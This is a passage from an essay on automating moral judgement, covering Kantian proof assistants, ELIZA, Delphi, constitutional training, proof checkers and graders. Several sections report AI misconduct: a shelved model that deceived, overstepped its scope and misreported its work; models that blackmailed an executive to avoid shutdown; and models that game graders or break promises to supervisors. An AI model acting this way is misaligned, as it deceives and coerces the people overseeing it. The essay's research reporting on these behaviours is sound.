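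A badly chosen description can also condemn something harmless. Critics of Kant have raised the case of a man who marries another man in order to share his life. If the only circumstance in his maxim is that he is a man, universal adoption would mean that all men married men, and sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians answer that the real maxim begins "When I love a man", and this one passes. Singh points out that this correction relies on the social knowledge that people generally marry for love. The proof assistant guarantees that the conclusion follows from the maxim it is given, but it cannot check whether that maxim describes the act properly.

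### The state of the field

These three projects belong to a small literature. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines in enough detail to build them. Two philosophers and a computer scientist then classified the machines by moral theory, but after several rounds they could not agree on four of the papers. Evidently, it can be unclear which theory a program implements even when the program is exact.

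By 2025, programs that start from a theory still had the problem the Andersons and Singh had faced. Zhong and colleagues report that people currently have to put all the relevant information into a formal representation by hand. Nearly half of the papers they examined on such programs contained no evaluation, probably because many of the ideas were not complete enough to run. Results are also hard to compare because the field has no standard measure of success and its researchers work on very different problems. Zhong and colleagues add that difficulties identified in 2006 persist, including how to connect abstract rules with specific situations and which ethical theory to use.

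Programmed theories do better in narrow settings with known rules. Zhong and colleagues describe a system for aircraft that Louise Dennis and colleagues built in 2016. It ranks rules such as avoiding collisions with people and with other aircraft, and can break the official Rules of the Air when its ethical rules require it. Dennis and colleagues checked it with a model checker, which examines every possible run of the program in a given scenario. A hospital would value this kind of guarantee for a rule against sending results to the wrong person, but the guarantee covers only modelled situations.

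Other researchers train systems on many human judgements, which makes the systems more flexible in new situations but harder to explain. Zhong and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with explicit principles as the foundation and data as a supplement. Vivek Nallur, who helped make the argument from precedent, has since helped build a system of this kind. In 2024, Ramanayake and Nallur described an eldercare robot that normally follows fixed rules but can use expert knowledge about particular cases to bend a rule temporarily.

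Programs like these can now be combined with language models. *ArGen*, for example, uses its machine-readable rules to govern a language model's behaviour. A language model could also help a moral program. In 2022 Singh sketched an "ethics engine" in which one component would translate a real situation into a maxim, the Kantian program would test it, and another component would turn the verdict into an instruction. The first component was then an open problem, and Singh suggested that machine learning might help. A language model is now an obvious candidate, because it can read the patient's message and her record and propose a maxim, or a set of scores for a program like MedEthEx.

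This would save people much work, but the language model would then make the decisions that mattered most in the older systems. It might describe the same reply to the same patient as either "reassure a frightened patient" or "tell a patient something false". The proof assistant could then correctly prove that the first is permitted and the second is prohibited.

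## Learning a skill that nobody has defined: conversation and moral judgement

A language model that turns a patient's message into a maxim has no rules for reading messages, because it learned from examples. Of the three precedents that Nallur and colleagues cite, conversation is the closest to moral judgement, since nearly everyone can do it and nobody can fully state how. Even so, programmers began by writing rules for conversation.

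### ELIZA's keywords and templates

The best-known early attempt was ELIZA. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how the program worked in the hope that readers would stop thinking it intelligent. Each keyword that ELIZA looks for has templates that split a sentence into parts, and each template has patterns for putting the parts back together. Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", the program works like this:

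1. It scans the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "you".
2. It tries the templates for that keyword until one fits. In the template (0 YOU 0 ME), each 0 stands for any number of words, so the four parts are "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It takes a matching pattern, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, and puts the third part of the sentence where the 3 is.
4. It prints "What makes you think I hate you".

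Some keywords outrank others, and the program uses the highest-ranking one it finds. If it finds none, it prints a remark with no content or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

The word "hate" could be any other word, because no step depends on its meaning. Another rule replaces "I am" with "How long have you been" and keeps the rest of the sentence. If a hospital used these rules to answer messages, "I am very worried" would get a sensible question back. The reply to "I am the patient in bed nine" might also pass. "I am allergic to penicillin" would get an equally fluent reply and no warning to the doctor.

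Weizenbaum hid ELIZA's lack of knowledge by giving it the part of a psychotherapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. In the early 1970s, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. It kept running levels of fear, anger and mistrust that changed its replies. Evasive or hostile answers suited the character, so they didn't reveal that the program had failed to follow the question.

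According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted to study how people come to mistake such a program for an intelligent one, but a copy of ELIZA in the programming language Lisp spread among AI researchers and encouraged that mistake. His own version disappeared for decades. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024 from a printout in his archives.

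ELIZA was well suited to the step-by-step method. Weizenbaum named it after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could keep improving its speech. He stored the rules separately from the program so that people could add to them, and they soon wrote scripts in Welsh and German. But adding more rules of this kind did not produce a program that could discuss whatever subject a user raised.

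### How a model learns to converse from text

The systems that can do so started from a different task, which was to predict the next word. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The doctor will call you in the morning." The model sees everything before the last word and gives a probability to every word that might follow. If it gives "morning" a probability of 0.2, its error is

−ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6

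A learning algorithm works out how each of the model's internal numbers affected this error and changes each one slightly to reduce it. If the probability of "morning" rises to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7. The algorithm repeats this for an enormous number of words. The model tends to pick up grammar, facts about hospitals and the ways people usually respond to bad news, because all of these help it predict the next word.

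A model trained only in this way continues texts, and may follow a patient's question with three more questions. Engineers therefore train it further on examples of good replies, and then on comparisons. People see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to give each reply a score *r*, such that

Pr(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

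If A's score is two points higher, for example, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring replies. The people who compare replies never have to explain their choices.

One small step in this process is exactly defined, and that is the training task of predicting words. Engineers did not automate conversation one piece at a time, starting with greetings, then apologies, then jokes. They needed only a task with checkable answers that a system could do well by learning much of what conversation requires. Predicted words can be checked against the text itself.

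### A controlled Turing test

In 1950, Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to message a human and a program at once on a split screen. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

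Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, writes very short messages and does not know much about the world. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the program half the time.

| Program | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
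|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

In both groups of participants, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person more often than chance would predict. Llama's 56% was not reliably different from chance, which is still a pass under Turing's rule.

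The persona resembles the old trick of presenting ELIZA as a therapist and PARRY as a paranoid person. But ELIZA's role hid gaps in the program's knowledge, while GPT-4.5 had to hide how much knowledge it had. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators judged well when they treated a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity. They also argue against the suspicion that the models won by superficial tricks. The program competed against a real person in every game, so it had to seem more human than that person, and avoiding obvious mistakes would not have been enough.

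But the test is a poor measure of how well a program converses. GPT-4o could discuss almost any subject in 2025, yet it did no better on the test than ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Longer tests or expert interrogators might have identified GPT-4.5 as a program more often.

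Like common sense, conversation supports the weak conclusion of the argument from precedent, but not the step-by-step method. This evidence suggests that training a system on a great many examples of moral judgement and seeing what it learns would be a more promising way to automate ethics.

### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried this with Delphi. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes training Delphi on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, had made these judgements for earlier datasets. A user could type a short description of an act, and Delphi would reply with a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

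Delphi could take some account of circumstances. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please one's child as wrong. In the researchers' tests, human reviewers approved up to 92% of its answers.

The public soon found bad answers from Delphi. When somebody asked whether they should commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi answered that they should. A likely explanation is that phrases such as "if it makes everybody happy" usually accompany acts that people approve of, and crowdworkers had seldom judged examples that combined such a phrase with an atrocity.

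*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, also criticised the data, arguing that the researchers had grouped several kinds of judgement together and treated them all as moral. Delphi's answers included medical advice (drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad) and a religious rule (Mormons should not drink coffee).

Their objection also applies to the method. Delphi estimates *p*(*j* | *s*), the probability that people would give judgement *j* about situation *s*. This estimate is a good model of moral judgement only if the situations in the data are representative of those that call for a moral judgement, and the critics could not see how anyone would establish that they are. There is no list of moral situations from which to draw a representative sample, as there more or less is for British adults.

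Even a perfect estimate would be a prediction of what people think. If 80 of 100 crowdworkers think an act is wrong, "wrong" is the best prediction of what the next one will think. The 92% therefore measures agreement with people like those who supplied the data. It is harder to say whether there are agreed answers to score moral judgement against.

Current language models learn moral judgement less directly. They read a great deal of moral argument, advice and gossip while learning to predict words, and then learn from raters' comparisons, which favour replies that seem decent. Training on these comparisons can make a divided opinion look settled. Suppose 60% of nurses prefer that the hospital's program wait until morning to discuss a scan, and 40% prefer that it tell the patient at once. The scoring formula rates waiting only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher than telling. But a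 program trained to get the highest score will tend towards waiting every time, so the 40% will have almost no influence on when patients are told.

### Comparing models' judgements with people's

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a rule conflicted with the better overall result, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning that they more often favoured doing nothing.

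In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers changed the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models leaned towards "no" either way, but the human participants did not. A program with this bias might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether to send the result tonight, and "no" again when she asks whether to hold it until tomorrow. Those are her only two options, so one of the answers must be bad advice, and we can see this without a theory of disclosure.

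The researchers found the same biases with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source. If so, the models' makers probably added the biases by accident, perhaps by rewarding caution, and the models did not simply absorb them from human writing.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. A sample of 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

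These results are compatible. The second study measured how good the advice seemed to people, and a model that has learned from millions of comparisons ought to be good at writing replies that people like. The first tested whether a model's verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. A patient could be very satisfied with an answer that would have been different if she had worded her question differently. Both studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer models may not have these particular biases, but the difference between advice that people like and consistent advice would still matter.

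### Written principles in training

Another disadvantage of learning only from raters' choices is that nobody can read what the raters had in mind. AI companies now also write down how their models should behave and use the text in training.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described one way of doing this:

1. The model answers a request that is likely to lead to a harmful reply.
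2. The researchers show it a written principle and ask it to criticise its answer in that light.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism.
4. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.

Suppose the hospital's program tells a frightened patient that her scan is clear when it is not. Given a principle about honesty, the model might write that the reply is false and could delay her treatment, then rewrite it to say that a doctor has the report and will ring at nine. After enough such examples, the model should give replies like the revised one directly. In a further stage, the model compares pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices replace those of human raters in the scoring.

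OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes another method. Researchers give a model the relevant written policy, and the model reasons about how it applies to a request before answering. Another model that can also see the policy grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones. They then train the model on these without showing it the policy, so that it learns to recall the text and reason about it before answering. Delphi gave a verdict without reasons, but this model writes out reasoning that people can inspect, though that reasoning may not fully explain its answer.

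Anthropic has since replaced its early list of principles with a much longer document. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to create artificial training examples for its Claude models and to rank responses. According to Fortune (2026), the older approach used simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, while the new one explains to the model why it should act in certain ways. A company spokesperson told the magazine that, to show good judgement in new situations, models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

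Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) presents clear rules and cultivated judgement as two broad ways to guide a model. Rules make behaviour predictable, breaches easy to spot and the model harder to manipulate, but they fail in situations that the rule-writers did not foresee. Judgement can adapt to these situations but is less predictable. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement, but it absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, where a single mistake could be disastrous.

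Another reason the company uses few rules is that training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. If the company trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when this wouldn't help the person, Claude might also learn to put protecting itself before looking after the person it is talking to. Ordinary programs don't have this problem, because adding a rule about scan results doesn't change how a program handles appointments.

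The constitution does not define "good" or "ethical". Anthropic uses these words to mean whatever they ordinarily mean, and relies on the model having learned this from human writing. This approach is nearly the opposite of what Singh did with Kant. It could not work in a program like ELIZA, and it works now only because models learned to use such words before anyone defined them. It is still an open question whether judgement learned this way escapes the philosophical case against moral rules.

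The document is more specific than this may suggest. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits it with defining some of its terms, ranking priorities, giving many examples and separating strong duties from weak ones. He also reads it as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of users' interests. If he is right, a patient who talks to a program built on Claude is subject to a ranking of interests that neither she nor the hospital helped decide.

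OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and no customer can override them. Developers' instructions come next, then users'. Defaults apply when nobody has asked for anything else. A hospital that built its message program on an OpenAI model would be the developer. It could forbid the program to release results at night, and a patient could not override that rule.

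When OpenAI published the first version of the Spec in 2024, it explained why the document mixes rules with looser guidance. Broad objectives such as helping the user and benefiting humanity are too general to settle conflicts between them. Rules can settle such conflicts, and OpenAI wanted them where the stakes are high. It thought rules were unsuitable for many other conflicts, such as those over how to discuss a controversial subject, so it described defaults that developers or users could change.

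In Ratti's terms, the absolute prohibitions in both documents are rules and most of the rest are principles, which Ratti thought need a community to apply them. The companies are betting that a model that has learned from what communities have written can do much of this work while answering a message.

### Saying the right thing and doing it

A model that produces the right words has mastered conversation but only part of ethics, since a person can give excellent advice about honesty and still lie. Delphi and the studies of moral dilemmas tested what models say about an act, usually in a single reply. Many models now carry out long tasks as agents, and their actions may not match the moral judgements they would give if asked.

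OpenAI found a problem of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model in evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting what it had done.

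A plausible cause of these failures is that training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and a false report of success can look the same as a true one to whatever gives the reward. The failures are unlikely to come from not knowing that deception is wrong, since even much older models would call it wrong if asked. Suppose the hospital tells an agent to clear the night's messages by seven. The agent might mark forty as answered when it has answered thirty, and then, in reply to a separate question, correctly explain why a nurse should never do that.

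An earlier experiment shows that a model can reach the right moral judgement and act against it in the same run. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then sent the threat. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so these figures do not measure how often models would do this in ordinary use.

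The companies' written principles are supposed to govern conduct as well as speech, and training can include whole tasks as well as single replies. Some parts of conduct are easier to test than moral opinions. OpenAI could find fault with GPT-6.1 Astra without settling any dispute about the nature of honesty, because an evaluator can compare an agent's report with a log of its actions. The hospital could do the same with the forty messages by counting how many replies went out, though it could not learn from the count whether the replies were kind.

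## Checking the answer: what mathematics has and ethics may lack

Counting replies is a good test because everyone who counts gets the same number. Mathematics, the remaining precedent that Nallur and colleagues cite, has an equally reliable test for much harder work. A computer can confirm the correctness of a proof that took people decades to find, but moral judgement may have no such test.

### Why a computer can check a proof

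Every line of a formal proof is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier lines under a fixed rule. Here is a proof with three lines:

1. If the patient has asked not to know, the program withholds the diagnosis. (Assumption)
2. The patient has asked not to know. (Assumption)
3. The program withholds the diagnosis. (From lines 1 and 2)

The rule behind line 3 is that anyone who has "If P, Q" and "P" may write "Q". To check the line, a computer compares the words between "If" and the comma in line 1 with line 2, and the rest of line 1 with line 3. Both match, so the proof passes. If line 2 said instead that the patient's husband had asked for her not to know, the words wouldn't match, and the computer would reject the proof. The computer can do this without understanding what a diagnosis is, just as Hopper's compiler could work without understanding English.

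Finding a proof is harder than checking one because many different lines could come next at each point. If the rules allow twenty, there are about 10<sup>65</sup> ways to write fifty lines, and perhaps only a few of them end at the theorem. Checking any one sequence takes only fifty steps.

The computer cannot check whether the assumptions are right, just as it cannot check the maxims in Singh's program. This seldom troubles mathematicians, because most of them accept the same few axioms. But doctors who disagree about when to disclose a diagnosis are starting from different assumptions.

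### From the Robbins problem to 2026

In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked a question about the algebra of "or" and "not". If *x* + *y* means "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) means "not *x*", the following equation is always true:

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

Robbins asked whether all the other laws of this algebra follow from that equation and the rules that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. Nobody knew until 1996, when EQP, a program by William McCune, found a proof after searching for about eight days. The proof was short enough for people to check by hand.

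In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees were still only 99% certain that it was correct. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write out every step for a proof checker.

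AI has since taken over much of the work of finding proofs and writing them out. The usual proof checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that programs are correct. Proofs by language models need checking more than proofs by people do. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that models tend to fill gaps in a proof with plausible text, and that a model, unlike a colleague, has no reputation to lose by being wrong.

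One of the largest tests of the method was the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification proves that mathematicians' list of these building blocks is complete. About 100 people wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. A member of the Lean community (2024) wrote on its forum that getting humans to put such a long proof into Lean would be hopeless, and suggested it as a challenge for AI. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents did it in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

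The work exposed many misprints and omitted conditions in the published articles, along with 34 problems that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Specialists had accepted its faulty proof for decades. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by a different route.

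A checker can also give people reason to trust a proof before they understand it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. Together with an assumption that most computer scientists share, the conjecture implies that no fast program can approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than standard methods do. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said OpenAI's paper on it read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and asked an AI model to help her follow it. Some of the results came without a Lean version, so confidence in those depended more on human readers.

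In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that extends a conjecture from 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Lean version as 17.4 million lines. Nobody will need to read all of it, because Lean checks the proof. People do have to read the definitions and the final statement, which are far shorter, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For a hospital that wanted a proof that its program respects patients, the hardest work would be agreeing on the statement to prove.

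### What a checker adds to training

A checker also provides a reliable reward for training a model. The model attempts many proofs, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and the learning algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. This can work even if the model starts out very weak. If only 1% of its attempts succeed, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify.

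A slightly unreliable grader does much worse. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts, 10 of them right, and the grader accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It then rewards 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so five-sixths of the rewards go to mistakes. The model learns to make more of the mistakes that the grader is most likely to accept.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, two philosophers and a computer scientist, argue in their 2026 survey *Beyond Verdicts* that a good method of evaluating moral reasoning could also help train models to behave better, because verifying an answer is generally easier than generating one. They see room for improvement because models already understand moral concepts much better than they act on them.

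### Judging research proposals

A choice of research project is hard to check, because a proposal may take months to carry out and nobody sees what the rejected proposals would have produced. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this kind of judgement in AI safety research in *TASTE*, and had to use human opinion as the ground truth.

Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each set of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

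Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated that other experts would agree with the recorded answers for these pairs 77% of the time.

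The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the recorded answer on 60% of the pairs, which is only narrowly above chance with just 92 pairs. None of the other models did reliably better than chance. Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with research, since swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

Models do better when researchers can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and let them choose the experiments, while a separate program wrote the code. Scores depended on the quality of the result and the amount of computing the experiments used. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison with TASTE is only suggestive, because designing an experiment is a different skill from judging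 a proposal and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in TASTE. Still, both kinds of work seem abstract, and models did much better at the one with a measurable result.

If the hospital collected moral judgements in the same way, it could keep only the cases on which its nurses were confident and agreed. The resulting test would help catch bad replies, but it would leave out most of the cases the hospital wanted help with.

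### What models learn from an imperfect grader

When a grader can make mistakes, a model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers wanted. This is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a model that keeps promises because of that reward behaves the same as one that keeps them because its developers want honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

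1. They took a version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training, and made two copies.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

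They used documents because a model that reads about the grader's preferences in its instructions may recognise a test and act accordingly.

For a version of o3 from late in the run, the copy whose documents said that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, while the copy whose documents said that the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so further training widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the late version fairly honest.

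The released o3 also had safety training, so these figures do not describe it. This kind of training also doesn't always have the same effect. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are also far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That doesn't settle why they cheat less, because a model that follows its grader would also stop cheating once graders reliably punished it.

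This kind of motive does little harm with a proof checker, because Lean accepts a proof only if it proves the statement. Unit tests are less reliable, since a program can pass them all and still be wrong. A nurse who grades the hospital's replies for kindness is even less reliable if she sees the reply but not the patient's record. She would give "Your scan is clear, sleep well" a high mark, and a model trained on her marks could learn to send it to patients whose scans are not clear.

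### What could check a moral answer

A year before the argument from precedent appeared, one of its proponents, Nallur, surveyed programs designed to make machines behave ethically. The survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), listed how to validate such programs objectively as an unresolved problem. Researchers were using moral dilemmas as "whetstones" to test them, but a dilemma is a poor test if people disagree about its answer. This problem also hinders the step-by-step method, which needs objective tests.

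Researchers testing language models have mostly avoided the problem by choosing a reference answer. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues examined, 52 compared models' judgements with some standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts. Only 28 tested whether a model was consistent, and only 10 tested whether its verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept. Snoswell and colleagues want more tests of the last two kinds because they think reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct verdict to match.

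Expert agreement is still useful. Anderson and Anderson used it to test GenEth, and a program that horrifies every ethicist who sees it probably has something wrong with it. But experts can share a mistake, as mathematicians did about the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem until a check in Lean exposed it. The doctors who wrote a paternalistic code of ethics in 1847 also agreed with one another, and if they were wrong about how much patients should decide for themselves, no outside procedure could have shown them.

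A computer can check some kinds of consistency by itself. It can put the same question to a model in two wordings, as in the study where models leaned towards "no" whether "no" meant acting or not acting, and report any pair of answers that cannot both be right. This resembles proof checking, except that passing doesn't show the answers are right, since a program that lies to every patient would pass. The test also becomes less mechanical when the cases differ. For example, sending a result at nine in the morning and withholding one at eleven at night is inconsistent only if the hour doesn't matter morally.

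The philosopher John Rawls described a more ambitious form of consistency, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person compares their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. The hospital might start with the principle that patients should get their results at once. Its nurses feel sure that sending a cancer result at eleven at night is wrong, so it makes an exception for frightening results. Then a patient explains that waiting frightens her more than any result, and the nurses decide that their first reaction came partly from wanting to avoid an awkward conversation. They change the exception so that patients can choose in advance whether to wait.

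Lu (2026) suggests in *Meta-ethics and AI* that a machine could do something similar by detecting inconsistencies among its moral outputs and restructuring the procedure that produced them. GenEth already did a small part of this when it prompted an ethicist to resolve a contradiction between two cases. The method's weakness is that people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria. For example, a hospital that began by trusting the instinct to protect patients could end with a coherent policy of withholding bad news from them.

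Snoswell and colleagues also propose judging a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. Only 33 of the 69 papers asked models to justify their answers. Nearly all of them supplied cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out, and by the survey's count only one made models find those facts in raw information. The hospital could do better by giving its program a patient's whole record, including one line that says her husband reads her messages. A program that sends the result without mentioning the husband has missed a relevant fact, and an evaluator can see this without deciding what the best reply would be.

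Someone still has to decide that the husband matters and judge whether the reasons are good. A model trained to write better reasons may instead learn to write reasons that graders like. The reasons may also have little to do with the action, as Højmark and colleagues warn about models' written reasoning in general.

Imperfect tests can still catch many wrong answers when used together. In the earlier example, the grader rewarded 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones. If tests of consistency, accuracy and attention to the record removed nine-tenths of those wrong answers, two-thirds of the rewarded answers would be right. This calculation assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, which is disputed in ethics.

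### Whether there is anything to check against

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. According to Lu, it has been discussed relatively little in connection with AI. Its main positions have different consequences for the idea of a moral checker.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the question about the scan result has a correct answer even if every nurse in the hospital gets it wrong, and expert agreement is at best evidence of that answer. But this doesn't give anyone a way to find it. The Unbalanced Group Theorem was true even while its published proof was wrong, and mathematicians found the error only when they had a procedure that could detect it. A realist who wants to test the hospital's program will probably have to use the same consistency tests and expert opinions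 as everyone else.

Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce. Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Constructivism is the most encouraging view for an engineer, because people can write down a procedure and check whether someone followed it. Singh's program comes close to such a check for one reading of Kant. But many of the procedures rely on words that take moral judgement to apply. T. M. Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and a computer could apply it only after somebody had defined "reasonably". Constructivists also disagree about which procedure is right, and they cannot use one of the procedures to settle this without assuming that it is the right one.

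Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes and do not describe facts. When a nurse says that it is wrong to send the result at night, she is expressing her disapproval of sending it, or her commitment to not doing so. If they are right, a checker has no moral fact to compare her statement with. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn can still hold that some attitudes are better than others, and can criticise an attitude that depends on a factual mistake, conflicts with the person's other attitudes or would not survive further reflection. They need not regard testing a program for accuracy and coherence as second best, since they think there is no further moral truth to compare it with.

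Lu also considers error theory, whose supporters agree with realists that moral claims are attempts to describe facts but think there are no such facts. A checker based on error theory would reject every claim that something is wrong, including the claim that lying to patients is wrong. This would not help a hospital, which still has to decide how to answer its patients.

The differences between these views would matter in practice if a machine reached a moral conclusion that no person shared. Lu compares an AI that developed its own moral principles with AlphaGo, the program whose unfamiliar strategies professional Go players came to study and adopt. The players had good reason to take those strategies seriously because AlphaGo won. A realist might hope that the machine's new moral principle was a discovery, while an expressivist would ask whether people could come to share the attitude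 behind it. Neither would have anything like a game result to check the principle against, so both would have to judge the reasons the machine gave.

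## Whether morality can be captured in rules

Judging a machine's reasons would be easier if someone could write complete rules for what makes a reason good. Some philosophers argue that nobody can, because morality is not codifiable. Most of them were arguing with other philosophers, but their arguments are directly relevant to programs that start from stated principles.

### McDowell's kind person

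The philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. It is natural to suppose that she knows some general principles and combines them with the facts. From "comfort friends who are in trouble" and "my friend is in trouble", for example, she concludes that she should miss a party to talk to him. McDowell's argument against this picture is roughly as follows:

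1. If her knowledge were a set of rules, anyone who applied the rules mechanically would reach her judgements.
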